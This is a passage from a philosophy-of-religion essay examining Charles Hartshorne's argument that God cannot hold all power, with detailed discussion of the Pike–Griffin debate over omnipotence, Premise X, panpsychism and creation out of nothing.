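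Grössl doubts that the chess comparison explains enough. He asks how God could ensure that humanity will not destroy itself, or that some minimum number of people will freely love God. He thinks that to guarantee either, God would have to override someone's freedom, by stopping a person about to start a world war or by forcing someone to love, which is impossible.

Grössl's two cases are different. "At least one of these twenty people loves God" is a feature, because it is true of many complete outcomes, but it consists entirely of what other agents freely do. If each of them can refuse, then by independence there is a possible future in which all of them refuse, and no reply from God can turn a refusal into love. Human survival is more like a chess master's win over an amateur, which does not require the amateur to want to lose. Survival depends on what happens to the missiles as well as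 on whether someone decides to launch them. Grössl allows that God could limit the effects of certain free decisions without preventing the decisions.

Even if God cannot guarantee that anyone will love him, a large group may make it nearly certain that someone will. If each of the twenty people were as likely to love God as not, and their choices were independent, the probability that all of them refused would be one in 1,048,576. Some open theists hope that God can rely on such statistics. Grössl points out that these statistics may apply only to habits, not to genuinely free decisions. If so, God could not be confident of the total just because the group was large.

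### What Hartshorne's own examples concede

Hartshorne's argument therefore rules out one agent fixing a complete outcome when there are other agents, or fixing any feature that amounts to someone else's free choice. It does not rule out one agent fixing the result of a vote, the parity of a total or the winner of a chess game. This distinction fits Hartshorne's own statement that God's power "influences all that happens but determines nothing in its concrete particularity". To determine something in its concrete particularity is to fix every detail of an outcome or of some part of it.

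Hartshorne sometimes wrote as if more followed from his argument. In one example, a hypnotist tells a man that he will later open the window. The day is cold and the room is not too warm, but the man opens the window and gives ingenious reasons for doing it. Hartshorne denied that the hypnotist had programmed a particular decision. There are countless slightly different ways to open a window, and the man settled the timing, the movements of his arm and the reasons he gave. Hartshorne called these "the real decisions". He also noted that there might have been a slight chance that the man would leave the window shut.

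Apart from that slight chance, the example favours the hypnotist. He wanted the window open and it is open, and everyone in the room is cold no matter how the man moved his arm. If the real decisions are those left after someone else has settled what the man will do, then an agent can make many real decisions and still have very little say in anything that matters to him. The details of the man's movement show that the hypnotist did not determine everything, which is what Hartshorne needed, but they do not show that the man was free in any way he would have cared about.

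Hartshorne was more careful about Abraham Lincoln, who believed that the American Civil War would last exactly as long as God willed and that God could end it at any time by working quietly on people's minds. Hartshorne wondered whether Lincoln meant that God decides every detail or only "fairly large-scale matters like the ending of a war". In the second case, God decides only a feature of the outcome. Countless complete outcomes include a peace in April 1865, and they differ in what each soldier and politician did before it.

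Hartshorne mainly objected that Lincoln's belief could not tell anyone how to act, because nobody could know how long God wanted the war to last until it was over. Even then, a Northerner could not infer that God wanted the South's suffering to end, since the South could suffer in other ways. These are good objections to using the belief as a guide, but they do not show that it is false. The argument about A and B does not show this either, unless ending the war required God to settle someone's free decision, as "working on the minds of men" may suggest. The argument would not apply if God had ended the war by sending a storm that destroyed an army's supplies.

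In the 1987 lecture, Hartshorne compared God to a playwright who also directs the play. The actors determine the final details of the performance, and stage directions are only "hints or outlines". But a playwright's outline can determine a lot. Hamlet dies in every production that keeps to Shakespeare's text, however freely the actor delivers his last lines. If God's outlines are like that, many important features of history could be God's alone to decide. If they are more like suggestions that actors may ignore, God has less control in this comparison than most playwrights expect to have.

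### Setting limits

Hartshorne thought God's power went beyond suggestion, because God also sets the laws of nature, which limit what creatures can decide. In 1967 he called these laws the only acts of God that we can identify. These laws allow many separate decisions to add up to an orderly world. Gragg adds that the limits may be relatively narrow, and that they stop antisocial behaviour such as Hitler's from getting entirely out of hand.

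The effect of a limit is easy to calculate. Suppose twenty households share a well, and each can draw water, leave the well alone, or dig around it. Digging might open a new spring or let sewage into the water. With three options each, the households have 3²⁰ complete outcomes, or nearly 3.5 billion. Someone then lays stone around the well so that nobody can dig there.

| Options open to the households | Complete outcomes |
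|---|---|
| three for each of the twenty | 3,486,784,401 |
| two for each of the twenty | 1,048,576 |
| two for ten of them, one for the other ten | 1,024 |
| one for each of the twenty | 1 |

The stone removes one option in three from each household, which cuts the number of complete outcomes by a factor of more than 3,300, but every household still has a choice. In every remaining outcome, nobody has let sewage into the well by digging. Whoever laid the stone has ensured this without deciding what any household will do. In the last row of the table, the limits are so tight that they settle everything each household does, so the households are no longer agents. Hartshorne's argument rules out only that row for a world with agents.

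The stone also prevents anyone from finding the spring. Hartshorne believed that risk and opportunity were tied together in this way everywhere. He thought that all good and all evil come from many agents making decisions. AB is good when X and Y happen to harmonise, but it may be terrible when they don't. Hardly any limits on freedom would mean chaos, while limits that were too tight would leave only whatever good can exist in atoms and molecules. The best possible limits would therefore leave some risk. In the later lecture, he described ideal influence as leaving others free to decide, in such a way that the opportunities of freedom justify its risks.

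God could not remove only the disasters by limiting agents separately, because such a limit removes an agent's options, and the harm often lies in a combination of options. Suppose that Xavier and Yvonne's mother is allergic to wool and can tolerate one scarf but not two. To exclude the cell with two scarves, a limit would have to forbid one of the children to buy a scarf. Forbidding Xavier would also exclude the harmless outcome in which he buys a scarf and Yvonne buys a book. The table would shrink from four cells to two, although only one of the four was bad.

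With twenty people, preventing one catastrophe rules out many more of the other outcomes. If one combination out of 1,048,576 would be a catastrophe, closing one option for one person removes it and 524,287 others. Hartshorne did not make this calculation, but it supports his claim that nobody can remove all the risk from a world of free agents by making better laws. He did say that laws are general and forbid whole classes of actions, which is why they cannot pick out a single bad combination.

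People can avoid a bad combination without closing anyone's options. Xavier could telephone Yvonne, or the two could follow a common pattern without talking, which is closer to how Hartshorne thought God works. Hartshorne compared the world to a pianist's two hands. Neither hand determines what the other does, but they play together because the same musical design guides both. Free creatures follow a design less reliably than trained hands do, so he thought a shared design could make harmony probable but never certain. A family custom that sons give books and daughters give scarves, for example, will usually prevent two scarves, but Xavier can still give a scarf if he sees one he likes.

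Hartshorne thought that his view changed the problem of evil, leaving only the question of whether the limits God set allow too much freedom, given the risks. He called this a question of degree and added that we are probably in no position to second-guess God's answer, because we are not as wise as God. This modesty is easier to accept about the general level of freedom than about particular laws. A parent whose child has died of an inherited disease may grant that a world needs risk and still wonder what opportunity that disease made possible. Since limits can fix features of the world, it is fair to ask why God's limits did not exclude the disease. The argument about A and B gives no reason to think that they could not have excluded it.

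Hartshorne's God always moves second, but this doesn't give God the control that the second player had in the game with 0 and 1. Quoting the French philosopher Jules Lequier, Hartshorne wrote that even God waits to see what a person decides. God then responds to each decision with complete knowledge of what has happened so far. Moving second guarantees a feature of the outcome only if nobody else can undo the effect of the reply. The second player could control whether the total was even because the number they chose was certain to count. God's response influences what creatures do next, but they decide for themselves how far to follow it.

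## Having all the power and being able to overrule everyone

Someone who lets others decide may still be able to overrule them. A head teacher who lets her pupils choose the school play has given them a real choice, even though she could cancel it and pick another. Hartshorne's argument does not obviously apply to a God like that, who leaves creatures some power and therefore does not have all of it. In *God, Power, and Evil* (1976), the process theologian David Ray Griffin tried to extend the argument to any God who could overrule everyone. Pike mainly criticized that attempt in his 1982 article, and Griffin replied in *Actuality, Possibility, and Theodicy*. Both men cared about the problem of evil, but most of their exchange is about what it is to have power, and it can be judged on that alone.

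### Power and marbles

Hartshorne began a chapter of *The Divine Relativity* by asking whether, if God has all the power, we have none. Pike thought that only a misunderstanding could lead anyone to ask this. If one child has all the marbles, the other children have none, but more than one person can have the same power. Pike could shatter the glass on his desk, and so could his son, without either taking that power from the other. An all-powerful God could shatter it too. Pike concluded that theologians who call God all-powerful do not mean that nobody else has any power. Flint and Freddoso (1983) likewise report in *Maximal Power* that accounts of God's power have typically begun from the claim that God can, in some sense, do everything.

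Pike was right about the power to shatter a glass, but some powers do exclude each other. Suppose Pike could keep the glass whole whatever his son did. His son would still have the strength to break it, but would succeed only if Pike let him. Pike accepted that an omnipotent God would have this kind of power over everything creatures do, so Pike himself could break the glass only if God were willing not to keep it intact. Any number of people can have the same ability, but only one can have the final say over a particular outcome, so Hartshorne's question is reasonable if it is about the final say rather than about abilities.

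Griffin cited Luther and Calvin to defend his claim that traditional theologians gave God all the power "in effect", often while denying it. He pointed out that Luther affirmed it openly when using God's omnipotence to rule out free choice. Calvin taught that creatures have no power of their own to harm us, since God causes their movements. Calvin also rejected the idea that God's omnipotence is sometimes idle, and said that people who distinguish what God does from what God permits "babble and talk absurdly".

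Griffin thought Aquinas was committed to something similar. If God is pure act, with no unrealised potential, then it seems God has no unused power. Aquinas also held that God is simple, with no parts or separate faculties, so God's knowing is the same as God's doing. He therefore taught that God's knowledge causes all things, which is hard to reconcile with a God who merely watches what creatures do.

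The evidence from Luther and Calvin is good, and it shows that Hartshorne did not invent the view he opposed. The inference from pure act is weaker, because Aquinas also said that God could have made things that God has not made. Even Gier (1991), who was on the process side, put Aquinas with Augustine, Erasmus and Leibniz in *Three Types of Divine Power*, among those who think that God could exercise all power but delegates some of it.

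However, Pike claimed too much when he called his account of omnipotence the standard view, because many theologians shared it but not all. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga (1981), in *Reply to the Basingers on Divine Omnipotence*, doubted that classical theists share any one conception of omnipotence. He thought that Aquinas both affirmed and denied that God can bring about every possible state of affairs, and that Augustine was unclear.

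### Premise X

On the standard view, an omnipotent being could completely determine everything that every other being does, whether or not it ever does. Gier uses driving a car to compare this view with two others. On Luther's view, God is driving and we are children with plastic steering wheels. On the standard view, we are learning to drive in a car with dual controls, and God can take over at any moment. On the process view, we drive an ordinary car and God gives advice from the back seat.

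Griffin used "Premise X" for the claim that some being or beings could completely determine the condition of another actual being, including everything it does. If Premise X is false, the standard view is false too, because a power that nobody could ever exercise is not a power. Pike accepted this inference. As Pendergraft explains in *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion*, Pike had relied on the same principle in his best-known argument. If God has always infallibly believed that Jones will go to the beach on Saturday, Jones could never exercise an ability to stay at home, and so he does not have that ability.

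Griffin argued that Premise X implies that some actual beings could have no power at all. He thought that anything God could completely determine would be powerless, so a God who could determine everything would have all the power. If he was right, the standard view is just the monopolistic view in other words and is incoherent for the same reason.

Griffin also argued that the phrase "powerless actuality" is meaningless because nobody has experienced such a thing. Pike replied that nobody has seen a geometrical point either, yet Whitehead had shown that we can reach the idea of one from a series of ever smaller concentric circles. Pike suggested that we might similarly start with the wave that carries a surfer, go on to a child's touch on the shoulder, and continue to the idea of something with no power at all. He added that if a phrase is meaningless, any sentence denying that it applies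 to something is meaningless too, so "No actual being is powerless", which Griffin needed to be true, would be nonsense.

Griffin answered that we can understand what someone means by a phrase without agreeing that it is ultimately meaningful. He also thought that Whitehead's method could not work here, because a point is only a possibility and an actual thing is not. These replies explain how he could discuss powerless things while calling the phrase meaningless, but they give no reason to think that such things are impossible. Never having encountered a powerless thing is weak evidence that there could not be any, and most people believe they have encountered many, such as stones.

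### Having power and using it

Pike's main objection was that having power is different from exercising it. In one of his examples, a father could determine what his daughter's arm does by holding it still, but he lets her move it. In the other, he leaves his own arm limp and lets her lift it. She determines where it goes, but he still has the power to move it. Neither of them is powerless, so it does not follow that a creature has no power just because God could completely determine what it does.

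If a creature settles something for itself, then God has not determined it. Hartshorne's argument that no agent alone decides a joint outcome supports that much, but it does not follow that God *could not* have determined it. Pike rejected that inference, which is tempting because its conclusion resembles the true claim. In the same way, it is necessarily true that if Anna is sitting in a chair, the chair is not empty, but the chair could still have been empty.

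Griffin first replied that Pike had picked the wrong kind of power. "Moving an arm" leaves out nearly everything that happens in the muscles, the blood vessels and their molecules, and the daughter controls none of that. More importantly, the father *chooses* to leave his arm limp. Griffin had that power to choose in mind, and he quoted a poster that read "Not to decide is to decide." To determine everything her father did, the daughter would have to determine his choices as well as his arm's movements.

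This is a good criticism of the examples. They show that someone can have the power to raise an arm without using it, but not that someone could still have the power to choose while another being determined all his choices.

Griffin's other reply concerned the times when the stronger party does nothing. Suppose the father could switch on and off his control over all his daughter's desires, feelings and decisions. She would have no power of her own while the control was on. Griffin thought we would be reluctant to say that she had any when it was off, because her power would be only "bestowed or loaned" and all the power in the relationship would really be his.

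The conclusion goes too far, though the reluctance is understandable. A football manager can take a striker off at any minute, yet while she is on the pitch she decides whether to shoot. Similarly, the daughter has no power against her father, in the sense that she cannot bring about anything he is determined to prevent, but she can still have some power. If God left the control off, creatures would settle things that nobody else settled, and God would not have all the power. The standard view therefore does not reduce to the monopolistic view, and Pike is right on this point. This leaves open whether power that God could withdraw is really a creature's own, which depends partly on whether God made everything from nothing.

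### The argument Pike built for his opponents

The standard view might still be incoherent for some other reason. Pike thought so little of Griffin's explicit argument that he constructed a better one for him. He began by making Premise X stronger. An omnipotent being would have to be able to determine everything a creature did even if the creature was trying as hard as it could to determine itself. The argument then runs as follows:

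1. Suppose that A has this power over an actual creature, B. Then there is a possible situation in which A uses the power while B tries its hardest.
2. Principle P: anyone who makes every effort to do something, and fails, does not have the power to do it.
3. So in that situation B has no power to determine itself.
4. Assumption T: every actual being has some power to determine itself and some power to determine others, and it would be a contradiction to deny this.
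5. So B is not an actual being in that situation, although we supposed that it was. The situation is therefore impossible.
6. A power that nobody could exercise is not a power, so no being could be omnipotent on the standard view.

Pike considered the argument valid, so he had to reject Principle P or Assumption T. He rejected both.

Pike objected to Principle P by imagining himself trying with all his might to raise his arm while a much stronger person held it down. Principle P implies that he no longer has the power to raise it. Pike preferred to say that he has the power but that the other person is preventing him from using it. If that person let go, everyone would see that he is not like a dead man or a rag doll. He suggested the same test for a creature that an omnipotent being has overpowered. If the creature would determine its own activities once God let go, it must have had some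 kind of power all along. Pike concluded that power "survives nonexercise, and it also survives overpower."

That is true of power in one familiar sense. A pianist on a long flight still has the power to play the piano. But Hartshorne meant that creatures do settle things, not just that they would if God let them. Pike's power to raise his arm does not settle where the arm is while someone else is holding it down.

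A defender of Hartshorne could therefore drop Principle P and strengthen Assumption T to say that every actual being must in fact settle something. A creature that God had overpowered in every respect would settle nothing, so it could not be actual, even if it could settle something once God let go. The example of the arm does not count against this version. The argument then depends entirely on the stronger Assumption T, which is the more demanding form of Hartshorne's premise that whatever is actual has some power of its own.

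Griffin found another fault in the example. Making an effort is itself something a creature does, so if A determines everything B does, A also determines B's efforts. B then has no effort of its own for A to overcome, and the strengthened Premise X contradicts itself.

This is Griffin's best point in the exchange. The man whose arm is pinned can still struggle, shout or decide to kick, because the person holding him has determined only the position of one arm. The pinned man still has power, but nobody has determined everything he does, so the example cannot show what power he would keep if someone did.

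Pike could recover by dropping the clause about effort, although he said that the standard view presupposes it. The original Premise X does not mention effort. A defender of the standard view could say that God can determine a creature's efforts along with everything else about it, and that the creature would be a puppet while God did so. This is not obviously a contradiction. It is impossible only if nothing actual could be a complete puppet, so the dispute again depends on Assumption T.

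### The dancer and the dance

To explain why a complete puppet could not be actual, Griffin turned to Whitehead's theory that the world is made of brief events. He thought that the true individuals are the momentary experiences that make up a person's mind, and that each makes its own decision before it influences anything else, including the brain cells through which it moves the arm.

On this account, having the power to decide is the same as using it. "An individual is its activity," Griffin wrote, "and its activity is its exercise of power." Pike seems to have thought that a person is separate from their activity and would still be there if someone stopped it. For Griffin, a person at any moment is that activity, so if God determined all of it, no separate person would remain who could decide things if God stopped interfering.

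If this account is true, it supports Griffin's claim that every actual being has some power to determine itself, because an individual that is nothing but an act of deciding cannot exist without deciding anything. But much of the argument then depends on a theory that few people hold. Griffin had seemed to say that the claim was true by definition, and Pike objected that it could not be. Descartes believed that material objects are actual but have no power to determine themselves, and though he may have been wrong about matter, he did not misunderstand the words "actual being".

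Pike added that Whitehead had offered the theory only as a working hypothesis. Whitehead compared his method to the flight of an aeroplane. A philosopher starts with observations in one field, such as physics or psychology, takes off into a generalisation about everything, and lands to see whether it fits the facts in other fields.

Griffin replied that he too was offering a hypothesis and gave three reasons to accept it. We experience ourselves as partly determining what we do, so we know that such beings are possible. Whitehead had shown how the whole world could be made of such beings. The hypothesis also helps to explain how a good God could coexist with evil.

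The first reason shows that some beings determine themselves, and the second shows that perhaps all of them do. The third will appeal mainly to people who already believe in a good God. None of the three establishes Assumption T, which is that a being that did not determine itself would be impossible.

Griffin also explained that creatures' having power "of their own" partly meant, for him, that nobody else, not even God, could completely determine what they do. He conceded that Pike might mean something weaker by the phrase, and that this part of their disagreement might be only about words. Someone can define a wild horse as a horse that nobody could ever ride, and then prove that nobody could ride a wild horse, but the proof doesn't show that any horses are wild in that sense. Hartshorne's notion of an agent does not by itself require that nobody else could completely determine what the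 agent does. When Anna orders tea at the café, she settles something that was not already settled, even if someone else could have stepped in but did not.

Some classical theists accept part of this argument. Plantinga held that God cannot cause Eve to take the apple freely, because if God causes her to take it, she does not take it freely. The philosophers David and Randall Basinger emphasize this agreement in *Divine Omnipotence* (1981), where they restate Premise X to be about a "self-determining" being and point out that Plantinga rejects that version. With that word added, however, almost anyone who believes in libertarian freedom can reject the premise. Plantinga still thought that God could have made a world in which nothing except God was self-determining, whereas Griffin denied that such a world was possible.

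### Two kinds of impossibility

Pike complained that it was unclear what Griffin thought was wrong with Premise X, because Griffin sometimes treated it as a contradiction and sometimes as false for metaphysical reasons. "Some bachelors are married" is a contradiction, and anyone who understands the words can see that it is false. A metaphysical principle, as Pike understood it, is a very general claim about what the world is like, and someone can deny it without contradicting himself.

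The difference affects how much power God must have. If it is only a metaphysical principle that no being can completely determine another, then we can consistently describe worlds in which the principle fails. A God with the greatest consistently conceivable power could presumably bring about such a world. Pike admitted that there might be a hidden contradiction in saying so, but he thought it was up to Griffin to find it. Unless Griffin found it, his God would have less than perfect power.

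Griffin denied that there are two kinds of possibility here. We can use logic to check whether statements conflict, but we have to supply the statements. To decide whether one actual being could determine another, we must first say what an actual being is, which is a question for metaphysics. He added that a true metaphysical principle holds in any possible world, although people often make mistakes in stating one. Anything that conflicts with such a principle is not really possible, so Hartshorne's reply to the charge of limiting God still holds.

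Griffin was right that being unable to do something really impossible does not make God less powerful. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything but H₂O, although no one can derive a contradiction from "water is not H₂O" by logic alone. If they are right, being unable to make water without hydrogen does not make God weaker.

People can abuse this kind of reply. Pendergraft recounts how Pike invented a being called Gid, who by definition makes only leather sandals. "Gid makes a leather belt" is then inconsistent, so Gid can do everything that it would be consistent for Gid to do. Gid is still limited, because we can conceive of someone who also makes belts. Hartshorne's God differs from Gid if, as Hartshorne claimed, no conceivable being could determine everything that others do.

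But Pike was right that somebody has to show that this claim is true. Many mathematicians believe that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If they are right, it is necessarily true, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can accuse a doubter of contradicting himself. Griffin can likewise consistently offer his principle as a hypothesis and say that, if true, it is necessarily true. But until he proves it, he can say only that the standard view is impossible *if* his account of actual beings is right, not that the view makes no sense.

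Pak, who has examined Griffin's criticisms of traditional theism at length, calls it illegitimate to judge the traditional view of omnipotence by the process hypothesis. That is too harsh, because someone who finds the hypothesis plausible has a reason to reject the traditional view, even though the hypothesis does not show that the view is incoherent.

### Determining some things and not others

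Pike then asked what would follow if Griffin had refuted the standard view after all. Griffin, following Hartshorne, assumed that the only alternative was the social view, on which God influences creatures but does not determine what they do. Pike pointed out that there is a view in between, which he called the selective view, on which God could determine some of what each creature does but not all of it. For example, God might be able to determine whether a man walks, but not what he says. God would not completely determine anyone, so the selective view could be true even if Premise X were false. To exclude it, a process theist would have to show that the most harmful actions are never among those God could determine. Pike did not see how anyone could show that, and Griffin's reply did not address it.

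Whitehead's theory offers part of an answer. If each moment of choosing is a complete individual, then completely determining even one of a man's choices means completely determining an individual. A process theist who rejects Premise X can therefore deny that God could make a man decide not to fire a gun. It is harder to deny that God could jam the gun, because the man would still have made his own decision and God would have determined only that no shot followed.

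Griffin might object that no one could determine every tiny event in a gun, any more than the daughter could determine every molecule in her father's arm, but she did not need to. He was right that "moving an arm" is a very abstract description of what happens in a body, but the features such descriptions pick out are often what people care about. A gaoler who wants a prisoner to stay in his cell only has to lock the door, and does not have to determine whether the prisoner paces, sleeps or shouts.

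David Basinger has defended a God who has this kind of control. His *Is an Amipotent God Preferable to the God of Freewill Theism?*, a reply to the theologian Thomas Jay Oord, discusses an argument much like Griffin's. Oord thought that when God overrides a human choice, God exerts all the power and the human exerts none. If creatures must exert power to be creatures, the human would then have to stop existing or become divine. Basinger answers that God changes the outcome of a decision but leaves the person able to decide. For example, parents who carry a child to bed have not stopped the child from deciding to stay up. Basinger admits that the child has lost the ability to act freely.

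In a short response printed with the essay, Oord said he could not see how creatures could deserve praise or blame if God interrupts the results of their choices. But a man who tries to shoot his neighbour is to blame even if the gun jams. Oord's worry would be more serious if God intervened every time, because people who learned that none of their decisions had any effect would have little reason to go on making them. Even then, they would still have the power to decide, so Basinger has the stronger argument on this point.

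Gier, by contrast, argued that the standard view amounts to the monopolistic view. He was discussing a later paper in which Pike compared God's power to an electrical circuit. Two people, Arthur and Bailey, have switches connected to the same light bulb. In one arrangement, Bailey can press his switch as often as he likes, but only Arthur can turn on the light. In another, Arthur sets his switches so that Bailey can turn it on too. Arthur has given Bailey some control without losing any, because he can take full control again whenever he wants. Gier objected that Pike had left out the source of the electricity. If God also supplies the power with which Arthur and Bailey press their switches, then God has all of it. Gier added that God could one day take over permanently, as many Christians expect at the Last Judgment.

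Neither objection shows that God now has all the power. A power station supplies every lamp in a city but does not determine when anyone turns one on. Gier anticipated this comparison and answered that God, unlike a power station, has knowledge and a will, and would therefore be responsible for a fire in the wiring. That may be so, but one person can share the blame for something another person decided. And God's ability to take over permanently in the future does not mean that God has already done so.

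In the same article, Gier conceded the most important point for the selective view, that God would not have a monopoly of power if he could stop people only from carrying out their choices and not from making them. Gier drew this distinction following Basinger's earlier work. God would stop Pharaoh from making a choice by hardening his heart so that he could not even want to free the Hebrews. God would stop him from carrying out a choice by holding him back after he had freely decided to jump into the Nile.

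He rejected that God for other reasons. Like the process theists who answered Basinger, he doubted that a God without a body could restrain anyone, and he thought that orthodox Christians need a God who can harden hearts. The first reason concerns how God could act on the world and the second concerns what Christians believe, so neither is an argument from the division of power. If God could jam a gun or hold back Pharaoh by any means, creatures might make all their own decisions and God could still determine which decisions had any effect.

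## Whether the division of power is necessary or granted

If people have libertarian freedom, they settle some things for themselves, and no being has all the power. A theist can accept this and add that God chose to share power and could take it back. Hartshorne thought God never had that choice. To show this, he had to defend the claims that every individual thing partly determines itself and that God could never have been the only individual. If the first is false, God could have created only powerless things. If the second is false, God could have kept all the power by creating nothing, and creatures may have only power that God granted and could take back.

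### From adults to atoms

Hartshorne first addressed people who already believe in human freedom. He wrote that an infant is much less intelligent than an adult chimpanzee by every test that seems applicable, so anyone who allows the infant some freedom has little reason to deny it to the chimpanzee. He extended this reasoning down to atoms "and still farther". He also had a religious motive. Human freedom cannot explain most of the hunger, wounds and parasites that animals suffer, but if everything in nature makes small decisions, much of that suffering may occur without anyone having planned it.

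A series like this shows that it is hard to say where a capacity stops, but the capacity may still stop somewhere. Adults, infants, chimpanzees and worms all digest food, yet nobody concludes that atoms have a slight power of digestion. Hartshorne needed a reason to think that deciding is less like digestion and more like having weight, which everything in the series does.

In a passage that Edwards (2019) quotes in *Conflicting Process Theodicies*, Hartshorne turned to physics and explained that the laws of nature are exact only because they cover large numbers of similar events. Coins behave in the same way. With 100 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5, or 10 per cent. With a million, it typically differs from 500,000 by about 500, or 0.1 per cent. For N tosses, the typical deviation is 1/√N of the expected number. A speck of radioactive metal with 10²⁰ atoms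 therefore decays at a very steady rate, although no known law predicts when any particular atom will decay.

Large numbers also explain why ordinary objects seem inert. The Persian poet Omar Khayyam compared people to helpless pieces that God moves around a chequerboard and then puts away. Hartshorne thought this description of a conscious animal was nonsense. Even a chess piece, in his view, is a crowd of molecules, and describing what a crowd does is shorthand for describing what its members do. A stadium may empty at a steady rate although each spectator decides when to leave. In *Clarke's Thomistic Critique* (1990), a reply to the Jesuit philosopher W. Norris Clarke, he concluded that God does not fully determine any portion of nature, because every individual creature, unlike a collection, has some freedom.

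The distinction between individuals and crowds is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. If an object appears to decide nothing, Hartshorne can always say that it is a crowd.

### Chance is not yet decision

Hartshorne held that chance is decision seen from outside. But it isn't obvious that an atom that could decay at any moment decides anything. Physicists can give the probability that it will decay within an hour, but that doesn't show that the atom has options or selects one. Hartshorne argued that the alternative is pure chance, with no explanation. He thought explaining chance as decision was "pure gain", because we seem to know from experience what deciding is.

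But a familiar explanation may still be false. People who explained thunder as a god's anger also replaced something unknown with something they knew from experience. Saying that the atom decided to decay at noon does not help anyone predict when the next one will decay.

Indeterminism in physics also leaves open what God can do. In *Traditional Free Will Theodicy and Process Theodicy* (2000), Griffin distinguished the claim that earlier events in the world determine everything from the claim that God does. Physics gives evidence only against the first. If earlier events do not settle when an atom decays, God might settle it. Griffin was criticising another philosopher, William Hasker, but his point counts equally against Hartshorne's appeal to statistical laws. Edwards adds that such laws describe averages, so they could not rule out a rare intervention. Turning over one coin among 10²⁰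 would hardly change the proportion of heads.

David Basinger uses his own experience to argue that some things have no power to determine themselves. In *Process Theism Versus Free-Will Theism* (1991), he accepts that his students choose their chairs and that his cat chooses whether to eat. But when he once stepped onto thin plywood and fell six feet, he had no power over the fall. He also observes that everything he knows of that makes decisions has a central nervous system, and he concludes that things without one make no decisions.

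Hartshorne could easily explain the plywood example, since a falling body is a group of many individuals and Basinger admits that he still had some control over how he responded. The point about nervous systems is harder to answer, because it gives a positive reason to think that the power to decide stops far above the level of atoms. A process theist can reply that we notice only large-scale decisions and may miss smaller ones. This leaves open whether atoms decide things, but gives no reason to believe that they do.

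Even if every atom decided something, Hartshorne would still have to show that nothing could exist without doing so. Pike called this claim Assumption T. Matter that determines nothing for itself at least seems conceivable. The philosopher Houston Craighead offered the universe before minds emerged as an example of a world without experience. In *Could There Have Been Nothing?* (1971), Hartshorne replied that Craighead had shown only that he *thought* he could conceive of such a universe. Hartshorne admitted that his own position also rested on intuition in the end.

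Hartshorne added that panpsychism, the view that every concrete individual has some kind of experience, follows from God's existence, which he had other reasons to believe in. This support is doubtful, because if this God is by definition unable to create powerless things, the argument is circular. Hartshorne's first claim is a consistent hypothesis about the world, but he did not show that the alternative is impossible.

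### Could God have been alone?

According to the doctrine of creation out of nothing, God made everything else without using any existing material. Many who accept it also believe that God could have created nothing at all, or only a single inert stone. On their view, creatures have power only because God decided to make creatures that have it.

Hartshorne doubted that a world of inert things makes sense. He called it a dead world, "probably not distinguishable from no world at all". On his view, the Moon's constituents are active even though the Moon is not, so we don't picture a dead world when we imagine the Moon's surface. This reply relies on his first claim. Someone who thinks a truly inert stone is possible will also think that God could have made one and nothing else.

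To rule out an empty world, Hartshorne examined what it means to say that something does not exist. "There are no dodos" means that wherever we look, we will find something other than dodos. Peters, in *Methodology in the Metaphysics of Charles Hartshorne*, compares a negative fact to the road not taken, a possibility that did not come about because something else did. If there were nothing at all, there would be nowhere to look and nothing to make it true that there was nothing. Hartshorne concluded that "there might have been nothing" is meaningless or contradictory.

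Dombrowski supports the same conclusion in *Prolegomena to the Concept of God When Dealing with the Question* with Plato's distinction between relative and absolute non-being. Relative non-being is one thing not being another, as a corkscrew is not a catcher's mitt, and it makes sense because both things exist. But he thinks that saying absolutely nothing exists is like speaking of a colourless blue thing, and that anyone who says it also contradicts it by existing.

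The last point is weak, because a sentence such as "Nobody is speaking" can be false whenever someone says it and still be true at other times. More importantly, believers in creation out of nothing do not have to say that absolute nothingness ever existed. They can simply mean that God did not make the world out of anything, just as "I had nothing for breakfast" means that the speaker did not eat anything.

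In his reply to Craighead, Hartshorne distinguished the idea of God existing alone from "sheer vacuity", but doubted that it was conceivable. He reasoned that "something non-divine exists" excludes no positive alternative. "Human beings exist" does exclude some, because other animals could have existed in our place, but any world would contain something non-divine. Hartshorne inferred that nothing could make "something non-divine exists" false, so it is necessarily true.

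This inference works only if God could not have existed alone. If God could have, then God's existing alone is a positive alternative that the statement excludes and that would have made it false. A classical theist will therefore say that Hartshorne left out the one case in dispute.

Hartshorne gave Clarke two further reasons, the first being that ideal power implies a contrast with power that is less than ideal. But a contrast between concepts does not require an example of each. The word "sober", for example, would still have a meaning if everyone stopped drinking. He also called it absurd that a supremely creative being might create nothing, because something is always better than nothing. This reason is more persuasive, but it concerns what God would do. A perfectly good God might be certain to create something and still be the one who gives creatures all the power they have.

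Hartshorne also objected that God did not create him out of nothing, because God "used my parents". Most believers in creation out of nothing would agree, because they apply the doctrine to the world as a whole. Hartshorne thought the world had no beginning, and he noted that Aquinas had accepted this as a logical possibility. But a world with no beginning could still get its power from God, just as a lamp that had always been on would still need electricity. Hartshorne had "no adamant objection" to calling God the ultimate source of all power.

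Griffin was less accommodating. In Edwards's account, he held that creativity belongs to the world as eternally as it belongs to God, and that God made our universe by ordering the remains of an earlier one, in a series of universes with no beginning. Edwards objects that our universe seems likely to expand for ever, which would make it the only one in the series not to collapse. This is a problem for Griffin's cosmology, but not for the claim that God has never been alone. Edwards, who accepts creation out of nothing, suggests that God may always have had some universe to love because there are many universes.

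### A God who keeps a veto

Free-will theism is the view that God gave people libertarian freedom and could withdraw it. Hasker (2000) writes in *The Problem of Evil in Process Theism and Classical Free Will Theism* that this God created everything out of nothing and can "overrule" what creatures do, but usually doesn't. Basinger, who defends free-will theism, explains that its God has a moral reason not to control events, whereas the God of process theism cannot control them.

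Philip Clayton, another theologian in the process tradition, combines parts of both views. He agrees with Griffin that all creatures, down to subatomic particles, have some freedom, but thinks God granted it. In his view, God originally had all the power and limited himself so that others could have some. Clayton believes God could still suspend the laws of nature but never does.

| | Could God have kept all the power? | Could God overrule creatures now? | Does God do so? |
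|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin | no | no | never |
| Clayton | yes | yes | never |
| Basinger and Hasker | yes | yes | seldom, if at all |

Griffin and Clayton would expect the same history, so however long God goes without intervening, nobody could tell from that alone whether God is unable or unwilling to intervene.

If freedom is a gift, though, we can ask why God gave it. Griffin argued that a God with unlimited power could have made creatures who enjoyed everything we enjoy and only *thought* they were free. They would have done no harm, and nobody except God would have known the difference. Hasker replied that if an illusion of freedom is good enough, an illusion of love should be too. He asked whether prospective parents would want a child who automatically did whatever they wished. Griffin answered that deceiving people might still be a lesser evil than the harm they have done with real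 freedom.

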